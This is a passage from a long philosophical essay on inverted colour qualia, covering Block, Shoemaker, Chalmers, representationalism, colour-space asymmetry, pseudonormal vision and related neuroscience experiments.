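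The amnesia then makes the realist's case harder to defend. Before it, the best evidence that the inversion had lasted was the subject's own report. Once the subject has forgotten, finding out whether the inversion is still there requires looking at the brain.

Shoemaker seems to have felt some of this pressure. In a 1984 passage that Dennett quotes in another note, he describes a kind of situation that he might not be able to rule out. If it is possible, he says, he must give up either the functionalist account of similarity or the standard conception of qualia. He would prefer not to choose, but if forced to, he writes, "I reject the standard conception of qualia". Dennett takes this as a reluctant step towards his own view, but the admission is conditional, and Shoemaker went on defending inversion for decades. The passage suggests that he was surer that similarity between experiences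 shows in what people think and do than he was about the qualia that are supposed to be similar.

Shoemaker was much more willing to accept inverted qualia than absent ones. In *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, a reply to Block, he argued that no creature could be functionally like us and have no qualia at all. Roughly, he reasoned that if such a creature could have all our beliefs about its experience, none of us could know that we had qualia. Dennett uses much the same reasoning against inverted qualia, but Shoemaker did not extend it to them.

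### Inverted Earth

Block and Shoemaker both assume that what an experience is like depends on the brain, and Block thinks the most powerful arguments for qualia need this assumption. The assumption rules out an inversion between two people whose brains are exactly alike, but it also suggests how a real inversion might happen. Suppose tomatoes cause activity that Block calls X-oscillations in an area of your visual cortex, and grass causes Y-oscillations, while in someone else's brain it is the other way round. If the quale goes with the oscillation, tomatoes look to that person the way grass looks to you.

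The functionalist has a good reply, which Block associates with Gilbert Harman. The two brains must differ in other ways, because X-oscillations make you say "red" and class what you see with blood and fire hydrants, whereas they make the other person say "green" and class it with grass. The functionalist can therefore identify the experience with the larger state that includes both the oscillations and these tendencies. X-oscillations in your brain and Y-oscillations in the other person's are then two ways of having the same experience. Block could point out that things look different to you when your own brain switches from X to Y, but this shows only what happens while the rest of your brain goes on treating X and Y in its usual way. Defenders of the inverted spectrum also tend to stress that nothing known about the brain explains why experiences feel as they do, so they have little basis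 for insisting that the smaller state fixes the quale. Block admits that the defender of inversion is "stymied" at this stage.

Block's *Inverted Earth* (1990) offers what he considers a better argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia*, he credits the example to Harman, one of the philosophers he uses it against. Inverted Earth is like our planet, except that everything has the opposite colour, so the sky is yellow and grass is red. Its inhabitants also use colour words the other way round, so "blue" means yellow. One night kidnappers drug you, put colour-inverting lenses in your eyes, change your skin colour to match the inhabitants', and leave you in the bed of your counterpart there. Because the lenses cancel out the inverted colours, the yellow sky looks to you as the sky always has. Your new neighbours call it "blue", and you notice no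 difference.

At first you are wrong about the colours around you, because you think the sky is blue and it isn't. But Block argues that after many years among these people, your words and thoughts will be about the colours that are actually there, and so will be right again. He borrows an analogy from the philosopher Martin Davies. If you could recognise Margaret Thatcher and moved to a planet where she had a double, you would at first mistake the double for Thatcher, but eventually your thoughts on seeing the double would be about the double. Yellow things would also now cause the experience that blue things used to cause, and that experience would guide how you dealt with them. Yet nothing would ever have looked different to you, so the quale would have stayed the same while its function and content changed.

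This avoids both difficulties with the older story. Nobody has to adapt to a change in how things look, and nobody has to choose between the smaller brain state and the larger one, because the whole brain can be the same. Block imagines that you have an identical twin who has worn the lenses since birth and grown up on Inverted Earth. When each of you looks at your own sky, your brains could be identical down to the molecules. You both say "How blue!", but your twin means that the sky is yellow. If each of you were asked to match your own sky to a colour chip from Earth, you would pick a blue chip and your twin a yellow one.

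Inverted Earth is a weaker objection to Dennett than to some other functionalists. Block aims it at "long-arm" functionalism, in which the role of an experience includes the things in the world that cause it and that the person acts on. "Short-arm" functionalism counts only what happens inside the body. Dennett's reactive dispositions belong to a person's nervous system, so his view sounds more like the short-arm kind. You and your twin share these dispositions, so Dennett can agree that the two skies look the same to you both.

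Block has a separate argument against the short-arm view. He suggests that beliefs, such as the belief that blood is red, are the natural candidates for the inner states that distinguish an experience of red from one of green. But someone might grow up in a room where a computer changed the colour of everything at least every ten seconds. That person would see colours without settled beliefs about which things were red. Dennett can appeal to more than beliefs, though. A person in the room could still tell colours apart and see which were similar, and might find some soothing and others exciting. Block thinks that culture and experience might explain such feelings.

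Byrne objects that in real life the lenses would disturb your vision in other ways, and that a fuller functionalist theory might avoid the example. Block answers that there could be people very like us for whom the example would work. Functionalists could hardly be satisfied with a theory that was true of our experiences but not of theirs.

### Qualia as biology

In *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?*, Block disputes Dennett's claim that human consciousness is largely a product of culture. He agrees with Dennett that culture can change how a Bach cantata sounds to people. But people who go barefoot in the Himalayas also have different feet from people who wear high heels all day, and nobody concludes that feet are a cultural construction. Block likewise thinks it is a "basic biological feature" of people that things look, sound and smell to them more or less as they do. He calls this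 phenomenal consciousness and believes that nobody can define it by its function, though his argument about culture does not depend on that.

If qualia are biological, brain science might reveal an inversion that behaviour hides. Block accepts this and mentions evidence that a few people may have the brain states for red and green swapped. Smaller differences are probably common. In *Jack and Jill have shifted spectra*, Block (1999) says there is reason to believe that colour experience is somewhat shifted between people of different gender, race or age, and that such shifts can support some of the same philosophical points as inversion. Of complete inversion, he wrote in 1990 that "we simply do not know whether spectrum inversion obtains or not".

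Finding out whether Invert and Nonvert have different experiences would take more than a good scanner, as in Lara's case, because they would give the same reports. A scan might show X-oscillations in one and Y-oscillations in the other, but someone who sided with Harman would say both were having the same experience.

Ross shows how the inversion story can also be used against the idea that qualia are brain states. Suppose that years after the surgery, the surgeon finds that your brain has completely undone the inversion, but you insist that tomatoes still look the way grass used to. If you are right, your qualia differ from those you had before the surgery even though the relevant parts of your brain are the same, so qualia are not physical. Block and Shoemaker do not find this version plausible, so presumably they would say that you are mistaken. That brings them close to Dennett, who also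 thinks that evidence from the brain can outweigh a patient's word. Block and Shoemaker rely on the patient's testimony when it fits their view of the brain, but they can't treat it as decisive.

### Chalmers and the dancing apple

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for arguing that consciousness is not physical, finds it conceivable that two physically identical creatures could have inverted qualia. However, *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) argues that in the actual world, creatures with the same functional organisation cannot have inverted qualia, even if they differ physically. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on outside inputs. Silicon chips could have the same organisation as neurons, and Chalmers thinks that if they did, at a fine enough level of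 detail, they would produce exactly the same kinds of experience.

Chalmers argues for this by supposing that it is false. There could then be a silicon copy of him, organised exactly as he is, that has a blue experience when he has a red one. He imagines a series of systems between the two, in which chips have replaced 10 per cent of his neurons, then 20 per cent, and so on, with each chip doing the same job as the neuron it replaced. Ten steps from red to blue cannot all be too small to notice, so two neighbours in the series must have noticeably different experiences, although at most a tenth of their parts differ. For simplicity, Chalmers supposes that one of the two is himself, seeing red, and that the other, Bill, sees blue.

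Next, surgeons take a silicon circuit like the one that makes Bill different and install it in Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch. Until someone flips the switch, the circuit plays no part in his thinking. When someone flips it, the circuit takes over from the neurons it backs up, and he is now more or less the same system as Bill. The apple on his desk, which gave him a red experience a moment ago, now gives him a blue one. If someone kept flipping the switch, his experience of the apple would alternate between red and blue.

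But Chalmers would not notice anything. The chips affect the rest of his brain exactly as the neurons would have, so he doesn't jump, exclaim or even get distracted. He is rational and paying full attention to the apple, yet its apparent colour switches back and forth without his forming any new belief about it. He thinks this is barely logically possible, and too implausible to accept as a description of the actual world. He therefore rejects the assumption that led to it and concludes that the silicon copy sees red as well.

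Chalmers also has an argument about qualia that gradually fade as chips replace neurons. It is meant to show that the silicon copy has experiences, but it can't show that they are the same as the original person's. A system whose experiences were halfway between red and blue would have experiences as rich as anyone's, and need not be wrong about them.

Chalmers admits that the dancing-qualia argument leaves some loopholes. It doesn't rule out very slight inversions, or inversions at the edge of vision where nobody is paying attention. It works badly if the switch controls half the brain, because flipping it might create a new person, who would have no change to notice. He thinks no theory that relied on these loopholes would be attractive. He also warns that if qualia did depend on what a brain is made of, they might be dancing all the time, because the molecules in everyone's neurons change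 constantly while the neurons keep functioning the same way.

Eric Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't find the result absurd. He says that if what passes from the back of the brain to the front is exactly the same in both positions of the switch, introspection might well miss a real difference in experience. This is a fair reply, since the switch works in a way that nobody could notice. Trying the experiment wouldn't help, because Chalmers predicts that he would report a constant red, and someone who believed in dancing qualia would predict the same report. So the argument rests on how implausible it is that a person could stare at an apple and miss such a change. Chalmers himself says that he has not proved his conclusion.

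The argument challenges Shoemaker and Block as much as anyone. If a quale is a neurophysiological property, replacing the neurons with something that functions the same way could change the quale. They would then have to accept that qualia could "dance", or switch back and forth without the subject noticing.

### Agreeing about the tests

A realist whom Chalmers persuades will agree with Dennett about much. If functional organisation fixes qualia, scientists who found that two creatures had exactly the same organisation could conclude that their qualia were not inverted. The two philosophers also rely on similar principles. Dennett thinks a change in experience that could never affect what the person notices is not a change in experience, while Chalmers thinks such a change is conceivable but not the kind of thing that happens.

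Dennett and Chalmers still disagree about what qualia are. Dennett thinks that someone who has described all the reactions has described the quale. Chalmers, who calls his position nonreductive functionalism, thinks that a law of nature connects the organisation and the quale, and that the law might have been different. Andreas Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle is consistent with worlds with other laws, where functional copies have different experiences or none. Chalmers doesn't think the argument could show that inversion is logically impossible, partly because it starts from the fact that he has experiences of a certain kind, which logic alone doesn't guarantee.

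The principle also has limited practical use. It applies to creatures whose organisation matches in fine detail, perhaps neuron by neuron, and no two people match that closely. So it doesn't establish whether you and your neighbour experience red the same way. To work that out, scientists would need to know which features of the organisation matter for colour, and Chalmers leaves this question open. Showing that two people react alike wouldn't be enough, since differently organised brains might produce the same behaviour. Dennett's test of comparing discrimination profiles is much easier to carry out, but on Chalmers's view it may not settle the matter.

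### Qualia as what experience represents

Representationalists instead hold that the character of an experience depends on what the experience represents, or consists in representing it. For Harman and Michael Tye, the redness you notice when you look at a tomato is a property that your experience attributes to the tomato. Many representationalists explain representation in physical or functional terms, for example by saying that a brain state represents red because red things normally cause it. If they are right, scientists could study qualia by finding out what brain states represent.

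An inversion would be a problem for this view if Invert and Nonvert both saw the tomato correctly as red and still had different qualia. Representationalists usually answer that one of them sees it wrongly. David Armstrong argued that even if half the population were inverted relative to the other half, one half would be in error, because the colour of a tomato does not depend on how many people see it a certain way. The drawback of this answer is that Invert, who sorts fruit as well as anyone, is under a lifelong illusion and is wrong even when she says that strawberries look red to her.

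Inverted Earth raises a similar problem. Fred Dretske held that what your experiences represent depends on what they evolved to represent, so it would not change however long you stayed there. But your beliefs might still change to fit your surroundings, and Fiona Macpherson objects that you would then be systematically wrong about how things looked to you. As a compromise, Shoemaker proposed that a tomato looks red to both Invert and Nonvert, but also looks to each of them to have a different "appearance property", roughly a power to produce a certain quale in perceivers like them. Neither is under an illusion, because the tomato has both powers. This keeps the link between experience and representation, but puts qualia back into the account of what experience represents.

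The table compares these positions on two creatures that react alike in every way.

| Position | Could their qualia be inverted? | Could anyone detect it, and by what means? |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional view of qualia | Yes | No outside test could detect it |
| Dennett | No, because a real inversion would change some reactions | Tests of behaviour and the brain would detect any real inversion |
| Shoemaker | Yes | Yes, by examining the brain |
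| Block | Yes, and for all we know it happens | Perhaps, by brain science, given a theory of which brain states fix qualia |
| Chalmers | Conceivably, but not in the actual world if they have the same functional organisation | Comparing their functional organisation in fine detail could rule it out |
| Representationalists such as Tye | Only if at least one of them misperceives colours | Yes, by finding out what their brain states represent |

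## Whether colours could be swapped without anyone noticing

To pass as Nonvert, Invert has to call tomatoes red and also agree with everyone else about which colours look alike, for instance that orange is closer to red than to blue. In 1967 the philosopher Bernard Harrison raised the problem that a colour which changes places with another still resembles the same colours as before. Other philosophers, including C. L. Hardin and Austen Clark, later raised the same problem.

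Shoemaker's argument works only if a complete list of which colours look alike fits Invert and Nonvert equally well. It would if the human quality space for colour were symmetrical, like a square, which looks the same after half a turn. In an asymmetrical space, swapping colours is like exchanging the names of Paris and Rome on a map of Europe. The map would then show Paris closer to Naples than to London, and any traveller could discover the mistake. So if a swap merely rearranges the colours people already have, sorting and matching tests would detect it unless the space has a symmetry. Experiments are needed to find out whether human colour space has one.

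### Swapping four colours

The Munsell system, which painters and scientists use to specify colours, spaces five hues evenly round a circle: red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Counting places the short way round gives a rough measure of how different two hues look. Red and yellow are one place apart, while red and blue are two, because purple lies between them.

The table gives these distances for red, yellow, green and blue, first as Nonvert would judge them and then as three people with swapped colours would. If red and green are swapped for someone, a tomato gives her the experience that grass gives Nonvert, so she finds tomatoes and the sky as alike as Nonvert finds grass and the sky.

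| Samples compared | Nonvert | Red and green swapped | Red and green swapped, yellow and blue swapped | Red and blue swapped, yellow and green swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow and green | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Green and blue | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue and red | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red and green | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Yellow and blue | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Someone with only red and green swapped would say that blue looks closer to red than to green, the reverse of what Nonvert says. Swapping both pairs of opposites, as philosophers usually imagine, also changes two of the six judgements. There are twenty-three ways to rearrange four colours, and on these figures twenty-two of them would be detectable. The exception is the swap in the last column, which leaves all six distances unchanged.

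Differences in lightness could make some swaps detectable. Colours vary in lightness and vividness as well as hue, so a full map of them is a solid rather than a circle, and the solid is irregular. Yellow is most vivid when it is quite light, whereas green, red and blue are most vivid when they are darker. Someone who had yellow and green swapped would therefore say that the most vivid greens were lighter than the most vivid yellows.

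These results depend on which colour map is used. The Natural Color System places each sample by how much red, yellow, green or blue people see in it, so those four hues sit at equal distances round its circle, like the corners of a square. On that circle, seven of the twenty-three rearrangements leave every distance unchanged, including the two that the Munsell distances expose. Detection depends on how many differences people can see, however, so choosing this map would not be enough to defend hidden inversion. Byrne notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people can distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. If Invert's whole circle had turned half way round, several bluish reds would have to share a single yellowish green, and she would fail to tell apart samples that look different to Nonvert.

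The psychologist Stephen Palmer identified three rearrangements that at least avoid the trouble with vivid yellows. The first reverses only red and green. The second reverses blue and yellow and also black and white, so that light colours become dark ones. The third makes all three reversals.

Other asymmetries among colours cause problems for these rearrangements. Yellow turns into brown when it darkens, and brown looks like a different colour, but dark blue still looks blue. Suppose blue and yellow, and black and white, were reversed for Invert. Chocolate would look pale blue to her and lemons a deeper blue, so she would wonder why everyone treats brown and yellow as two colours. The red–green reversal has a similar problem, because people see pale red, or pink, as a colour in its own right but see pale green as a shade of green. Red also seems warm and blue cool, and this may not be entirely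 because people associate them with fire and water.

An inversion that leaves traces could still go unnoticed, because the traces might be extremely subtle. Byrne points out that a red–green swap could be detectable in principle even if no one is in a position to know whether it occurs.

People with normal colour vision differ in smaller ways. In 1968 Leo Hurvich and colleagues asked fifty people to find the light that looked pure green to them, with no hint of blue or yellow. Their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. A light 15 nanometres to either side of a person's own pure green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to them. The differences come partly from the lens of the eye and partly from the light-sensitive pigments behind it. These differences shift how colours look without swapping them, and an ordinary laboratory test was enough to find them.

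### Matching colours without using their names

Most comparisons of two people's colour judgements assume that one person's experience of a red sample corresponds to the other's. A test of whether colours might be inverted can't assume this. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) tried to compare colour judgements without that assumption.

They showed people pairs of colours drawn from a set of 93 and asked how different the two looked. The participants, whom they recruited online, included 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported being colour-blind and whose reports the researchers checked with an online version of the usual dot-pattern test. Including each colour paired with itself, there were 4,371 possible pairs. Nobody judged more than 162 of them, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time. The method then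 worked as follows:

1. From each group's answers, a program placed the 93 colours as points in a space, so that colours that looked similar lay close together.
2. The researchers measured the distance between every two points in each group's space and discarded the names of the colours. Each group was now represented by a table of distances between anonymous points.
3. A program searched for the way of pairing one group's points with the other's that best preserved the distances.
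4. Only then did the researchers restore the names, to see how often the program had paired a colour with itself.

The program may split a point among several partners. Write D(i,j) for the distance between points i and j in one group, D′(k,l) for the distance between points k and l in the other, and G(i,k) for the share of point i that goes to point k. The program looks for the G that makes the following sum as small as possible over all i, j, k and l:

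(D(i,j) − D′(k,l))² × G(i,k) × G(j,l)

The squared part is large when two colours far apart in one group are paired with two colours close together in the other, so a good pairing avoids such cases. The search can settle on a poor answer, so the researchers ran it 200 times with different settings and starting points and kept the pairing that fitted the distances best, whether or not it matched red with red. They repeated this for 20 random pairs of groups, and the table shows the averages.

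| Groups compared | Same colour was the likeliest partner | Same colour was among the three likeliest | Same colour was among the five likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical vision with typical vision | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical vision with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Most of the colour-blind participants probably had trouble with red and green, so reddish and greenish colours lay close together in their space and far apart in that of typical participants. This difference made the program fail in the third row, even though typical and colour-blind participants' distances were fairly highly correlated (0.66 in one pair of groups).

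The first row is direct evidence for the asymmetry argument. If human colour space had a symmetry, the program would have had no way to choose between the true pairing and its mirror image, and would often have paired reds with greens or yellows with blues. Instead, using only distances, it did far better than chance in all 20 comparisons. Some of the asymmetry might come from the choice of the 93 colours, because an uneven selection from a symmetrical space would also be asymmetrical. The result still agrees with what colour scientists already believed about the space itself.

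The method could also find an inversion if there were one. Suppose Invert judged all the pairs and her red and green had changed places. Her distances would fit Nonvert's best if the program paired her red samples with Nonvert's green ones. When the researchers restored the names, they would see the swap.

But the published study could not have found Invert, because it compared groups. If one person in fifty were inverted, each group of 128 would contain two or three such people, and the other answers would outweigh theirs. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that one person would have to make more than 4,000 judgements to be compared reliably with another. Masafumi Oizumi, a member of the team, said in a University of Tokyo press release that questions about individuals would have to wait for such studies.

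People may also judge how similar colours are partly by what they know. Someone who has learned that pink is a kind of red might rate the two as similar for that reason, and Kawakita and colleagues accept that similarity judgements may contain such information. Studying young children might help, since they have had less time to learn these associations. According to Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues have developed a way to study conscious experience in young children and used it to compare children's colour perception with adults'.

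### What a matching structure proves

Kawakita and colleagues conjecture that two people can have the same experiences only if their structures match. They think other conditions may also have to hold, so they do not conclude that your red is my red.

They are cautious because a computer program can pass the test. A related study, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, applied the same method to people and to the language model GPT-4. Language models can produce judgements of colour similarity that line up with those of people with typical vision, but Kawakita and colleagues do not infer that such models see colours. GPT-4's judgements lined up with those of colour-blind participants only 1.08 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

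The philosopher Keith Allen makes the same point against press coverage that presented this research as the strongest evidence yet of shared colour experience. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, Allen also argues that a difference in one part of a structure changes the relations throughout it. If you see red differently from me, then your orange stands in a different relation to your red, and so on round the colour circle. This is a problem for anyone who thinks a colour experience is just its place in the structure. Two people's structures never match perfectly, and pure green alone varies by 30 nanometres from person to person, so on a strict version of that view no two people would share a single colour. A looser version would allow colours to be more or less alike from one person to another, as the measurements suggest.

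*Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) reports that research of this kind has largely confirmed that long-standing models of colour space hold across people, and can pick out subtypes of colour-blindness. According to the paper, the method should be more useful for taste and smell, where people know much less about how their experiences are related. Most people could guess that red looks more like orange than like blue, but it is not obvious whether most drinkers would find a dry red wine closer to a sweet red or to a dry white.

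### Reading one person's colours from other people's brains

Similarity judgements don't show what happens in the brain, where Block and Shoemaker would look for an inversion that wasn't visible in behaviour. If qualia are brain states and Invert's are swapped, red things should produce in her brain the activity that green things produce in other people's.

Bannert and Bartels (2025), in *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture Are Region Specific*, tested something close to this. They recorded activity in the visual areas of 15 people who were looking at reds, greens and yellows. They then trained a program to recognise the colours from some people's brain scans and had it predict what colour another person was seeing. According to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing*, earlier researchers had decoded colours from a person's own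 brain data, but nobody knew whether this could be done across brains.

This worked because colours produce a coarse spatial pattern of brain activity. Each visual area contains a map of the field of view, and some parts of the map respond more strongly to one colour than to another. The University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* explains that the pattern differs between areas but is much the same from one person to the next. Bannert and Bartels suspect that some functional or evolutionary pressure keeps it similar across people, but they don't know what it is.

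If one of the 15 had the usual responses to red and green swapped, the program would have tended to call red things green for that person. The study is therefore some evidence against large, common inversions at this level of the brain, but weak evidence against rare ones. If one person in 700 were inverted, a sample of 15 would include one only about one time in fifty. Technology Networks' *Do We All See Red the Same Way?* lists other limits. The researchers tested only three colours at two levels of brightness, all the participants had normal colour vision, and the scanner measures activity over millimetres of tissue, so it may miss how individual neurons encode colour.

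The coarse pattern may also have little to do with how red looks. A brain could respond to red more strongly in one part of its visual map because of the eye or the blood supply, and an inversion might lie in finer connections that the scanner can't detect. Bannert says that the study doesn't show that one person's red looks like another's. Bartels told Science News, in *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, that such findings can't show how it feels to see red.

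### Men with exchanged pigments

Genetics once seemed to supply a real case of inversion. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin had described the case in her dissertation as possible but imaginary. Three years later she discovered that vision scientists had already seriously proposed it. *Pseudonormal Vision* (Nida-Rümelin 1996) brought it to philosophers' attention.

The retina has three types of colour-sensitive cell, which she calls R-cones, G-cones and B-cones. Each normally contains its own pigment and responds most to a different part of the spectrum. Two channels compare the cones' responses and pass the results to the brain. If r, g and b stand for the average responses of the three types in some part of the retina, a simple model of the channels is:

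- red–green channel = r − g
- yellow–blue channel = r + g − b

A thing looks reddish when the first channel is positive, greenish when it is negative, and neither when it is zero. The second channel does the same for yellow and blue.

On the genetic model that Nida-Rümelin describes, red–green colour-blindness occurs when R-cones and G-cones contain the same pigment. Then r always equals g, the first channel stays at zero, and nothing looks red or green. Some colour-blind men have the G pigment in both kinds of cone, and others have the R pigment in both. Different genes cause these two faults, so one man could inherit both. His R-cones would contain the G pigment and his G-cones the R pigment.

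Suppose a tomato produces responses of r = 8, g = 3 and b = 1 in most people, which puts their red–green channel at +5 and their yellow–blue channel at +10. In the man with exchanged pigments, r is 3 and g is 8. His yellow–blue channel is still at +10, but his red–green channel is at −5, which in other people goes with seeing something green. He would still call tomatoes red, because he learned the word "red" from them like everybody else. Vision scientists call such people pseudonormal. In 1974 Thomas Piantanida estimated that about 14 men in 10,000 are pseudonormal. Robert Boynton, in a textbook that Nida-Rümelin quotes, thought that the reversal of their sensations would be "difficult, if not impossible, to prove".

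The asymmetry argument does not straightforwardly expose such a man. On this simple model, any two samples that differ by a certain amount in other people's channels differ by the same amount in his, so he can tell apart any samples that they can. People see more shades between blue and red than between blue and green. He would see just as many between blue and red, but he would experience them as bluish greens, so he would need more shades of bluish green than anyone else has. His experiences would therefore be the usual ones stretched in some places and squeezed in others. The asymmetry argument rules out a pure exchange, in which the usual experiences are only reordered, but it does not rule out this kind of distortion.

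Whether the swap could be detected depends on where the asymmetry of colour space comes from. If it comes from the light and the cones, it stays tied to the same objects, such as tomatoes and grass, and a pseudonormal person's judgements of similarity will be normal. If it comes from later parts of the brain treating positive and negative signals differently, his judgements will be slightly odd, and careful tests could reveal this. Nida-Rümelin argues similarly that if red sensations have innate effects, such as feelings, that green ones lack and that learning doesn't override, psychologists could find pseudonormal people by experiment. Otherwise, only examining the retina would reveal them.

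Nida-Rümelin uses pseudonormal vision against the functionalists who hold that the meaning of "seeing red" is a matter of causes and effects. They have to say that a person who sees red as green, but whose states have all the normal causes and effects, is a contradiction in terms. But scientists would have to find out whether pseudonormal people are like this, and in her opinion a philosophical theory should not declare incoherent a possibility that scientists take seriously. She allows exceptions if the philosopher can offer an alternative theory that fits the evidence equally well. In his reply to her, *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion*, Ross (1999) says it is crucial to her argument that vision scientists describe pseudonormal vision as a case of inversion.

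Dennett could dispute this description, because the man's reversed signal resembles the code of the colour machine in *Consciousness Explained* after its engineers changed it to negative numbers. If the rest of his brain uses a negative signal for everything that other brains use a positive one for, Dennett would see no reason to say that tomatoes look green to him. Janet Levin and Ned Block each pointed out to Nida-Rümelin that a functionalist could give much the same reply here as Harman gives about X- and Y-oscillations. She answers that colour scientists have always assumed, fruitfully, that a given state of the channels produces the same sensation in everyone. But nearly everybody they have studied has had the usual wiring, in which a given channel state has the same role in each brain. So their success doesn't show whether the state or its role makes tomatoes look red.

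### Does the retina know which cone is which?

Nida-Rümelin's case depends on a cone remaining an R-cone even when it contains the wrong pigment. She considers a critic who defines an R-cone as any cone with the R pigment, so that a pseudonormal man has ordinary eyes and sees ordinary red. She raises two objections. First, if a man's pigments were swapped in adulthood, tomatoes would start to look green to him, but the definition would imply that nothing had changed for him. Second, the definition would imply that the same neural state produces a sensation of red in one person and green in another merely because different light caused it.

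These are good objections to changing a definition, but they are weaker against a claim about how eyes develop, and later evidence suggests that something like the critic's proposal is biologically true. The circuits that compare the two kinds of cone seem to develop independently of which pigment a cone contains. If so, the nervous system sorts the cones by the signals they send, and a cone with the R pigment is wired as an R-cone from the start. A man with both genetic faults would then have normal colour vision in every sense. Even if cones have an identity apart from their pigment, the genes that exchange the pigments might also switch the channels, and the two changes would cancel out.

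This account also fits the adult case. His circuits would already have formed around the old signals, so suddenly swapping them would make tomatoes look green to him, and he would say so.

No researcher appears to have identified a pseudonormal person with inverted colours. Ross wrote in 1999 that nobody knew whether anyone had exchanged pigments. In the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in 2025, Byrne says actual cases of inversion are now unlikely, but that the fact that vision scientists took the possibility seriously should still give some philosophers pause.

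A qualia realist could place the swap in the brain instead of the retina. Perhaps two people's retinas work alike, but the same signal causes X-oscillations in one brain and Y-oscillations in the other. No evidence about cones could rule that out. But pseudonormal vision was interesting because known genes would have caused it, and nobody has proposed a comparable cause for a swap in the brain.

### Creatures with symmetrical colours

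Shoemaker admitted in 1975 that human colours might not allow a hidden swap, but thought it enough that some creature's colours could. People know from photographs and old films what it is like to see in black, white and grey. If a creature saw only these shades, its scale could be reversed, swapping white with black and pale grey with dark grey, while middle grey stayed in place. The difference between any two shades would be as large as before.

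Block also thinks that facts about human beings matter only indirectly. Pale red has its own name, pink, but pale green does not. Perhaps human genes make people unwilling to name pale green, he suggests, but there could be people with experiences very like ours who found it just as natural to name as pink, and genetic engineers might even produce them. As with Inverted Earth, one possible exception would be enough. If creatures with a symmetrical colour space could have inverted qualia, Block writes, "functionalism is refuted even if human spectra cannot be inverted".

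This reply is sound against functionalism as a general theory if symmetrical creatures are possible. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon argue that they are not, because every possible quality space must be asymmetrical. The black-and-white creature is a difficulty for one argument that might support them, which is that if a shade is nothing but its place in the space, two shades with perfectly matching places must be the same shade. The creature can see that the two ends of its scale are different, even if nothing about the scale shows which end is which.

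Other features of black and white might break the symmetry. Bright light dazzles people and darkness hides things from them, so white and black play different roles in people's lives. The creature would have to lack these reactions or have them attached to the opposite shades. The more of these reactions a realist removes, the less the creature's white resembles anything people know from films.

The asymmetry argument applies only to rearrangements of a single set of experiences. Another person might have colours that Nonvert has never experienced, related to one another in exactly the same asymmetrical pattern as Nonvert's. No similarity test could detect this, because every distance between colours would be the same. Palmer's isomorphism constraint holds that behavioural methods can reveal the pattern of relations among a person's experiences but nothing beyond it. Harrison (1999) argues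 in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint* that such a case is not even logically possible, because nobody can coherently specify two sets of experiences that differ in quality while all their relations are the same.

Harrison's claim is much stronger than anything the colour experiments support. The experiments suggest that if your neighbour has the same stock of colours as you, those colours are probably in the same order, but they don't show whether the stock is the same. People who wonder about their neighbour's red, though, are usually wondering whether it is the colour they themselves see in grass, and rarely whether it is an unknown colour that mimics red perfectly. The usual question has turned out to be much more open to evidence than Locke supposed.

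## Whether liking and reacting can be separated from how things seem

If Dennett is right that reactions make up an experience, anyone who loses some reactions to a taste or colour should find that it seems different. Dennett argued for this mostly with imaginary cases, such as a pill that made him like cauliflower. But neuroscientists can now switch off an animal's liking for a taste, brain injuries sometimes remove one reaction and spare another, and volunteers have spent days in goggles that invert their vision or change the colours they see. Qualia realists expect a core quality to survive when the liking goes, whereas Dennett expects only that some reactions will outlast others, because he counts recognising a taste as a reaction.

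### Mice that recognise sugar but do not want it

Chase says that the coffee tastes the same but he no longer likes it. In 2018, Wang, Gillis-Smith and colleagues put mice into something like this condition (*The coding of valence and identity in the mammalian taste system*).

One patch of a mouse's taste cortex responds to sweet things and another to bitter ones. Wang and colleagues traced the nerve fibres leaving each patch and found that both sets reach the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion and motivation, but mostly end in different parts of it. They hypothesized that the cortex identifies a taste and the amygdala supplies its valence, meaning its pleasantness or unpleasantness.

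The researchers first tried adding valence to plain water. They gave the neurons in either the sweet or the bitter patch a light-sensitive protein, and whenever a mouse licked a water spout, a laser activated the ends of those neurons' fibres in the amygdala. Mice licked much more when the light activated the sweet fibres and much less when it activated the bitter ones. Activating the bitter fibres even put mice off a sweetener, and activating the sweet ones overcame their dislike of quinine.

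Next, the researchers removed valence by temporarily silencing the amygdala. The mice lost most of their preference for sweet solutions and aversion to bitter ones. The rest probably came from the brain stem, which produces immediate reactions to taste even in animals that have lost the higher parts of the brain.

To find out whether the mice still knew which taste was which, the researchers had trained some of them on this task:

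1. The mouse had half a second to lick a spout that gave it water, something sweet or something bitter, in random order.
2. It then reported the taste by going to one of two other spouts, for example left for sweet and right for bitter or water.
3. A correct answer earned four seconds of water, and a wrong one a five-second wait.

After about two weeks, the mice were right more than 90 per cent of the time, even with sweet and bitter chemicals that the researchers had not used in training. Another eight mice learned to lick after a bitter taste and hold back after a sweet one, the opposite of what mice naturally do, and were just as accurate. Silencing the amygdala did not significantly change either group's accuracy, although the same animals had stopped caring about the tastes. But silencing the sweet patch of the cortex badly impaired their recognition of sweetness.

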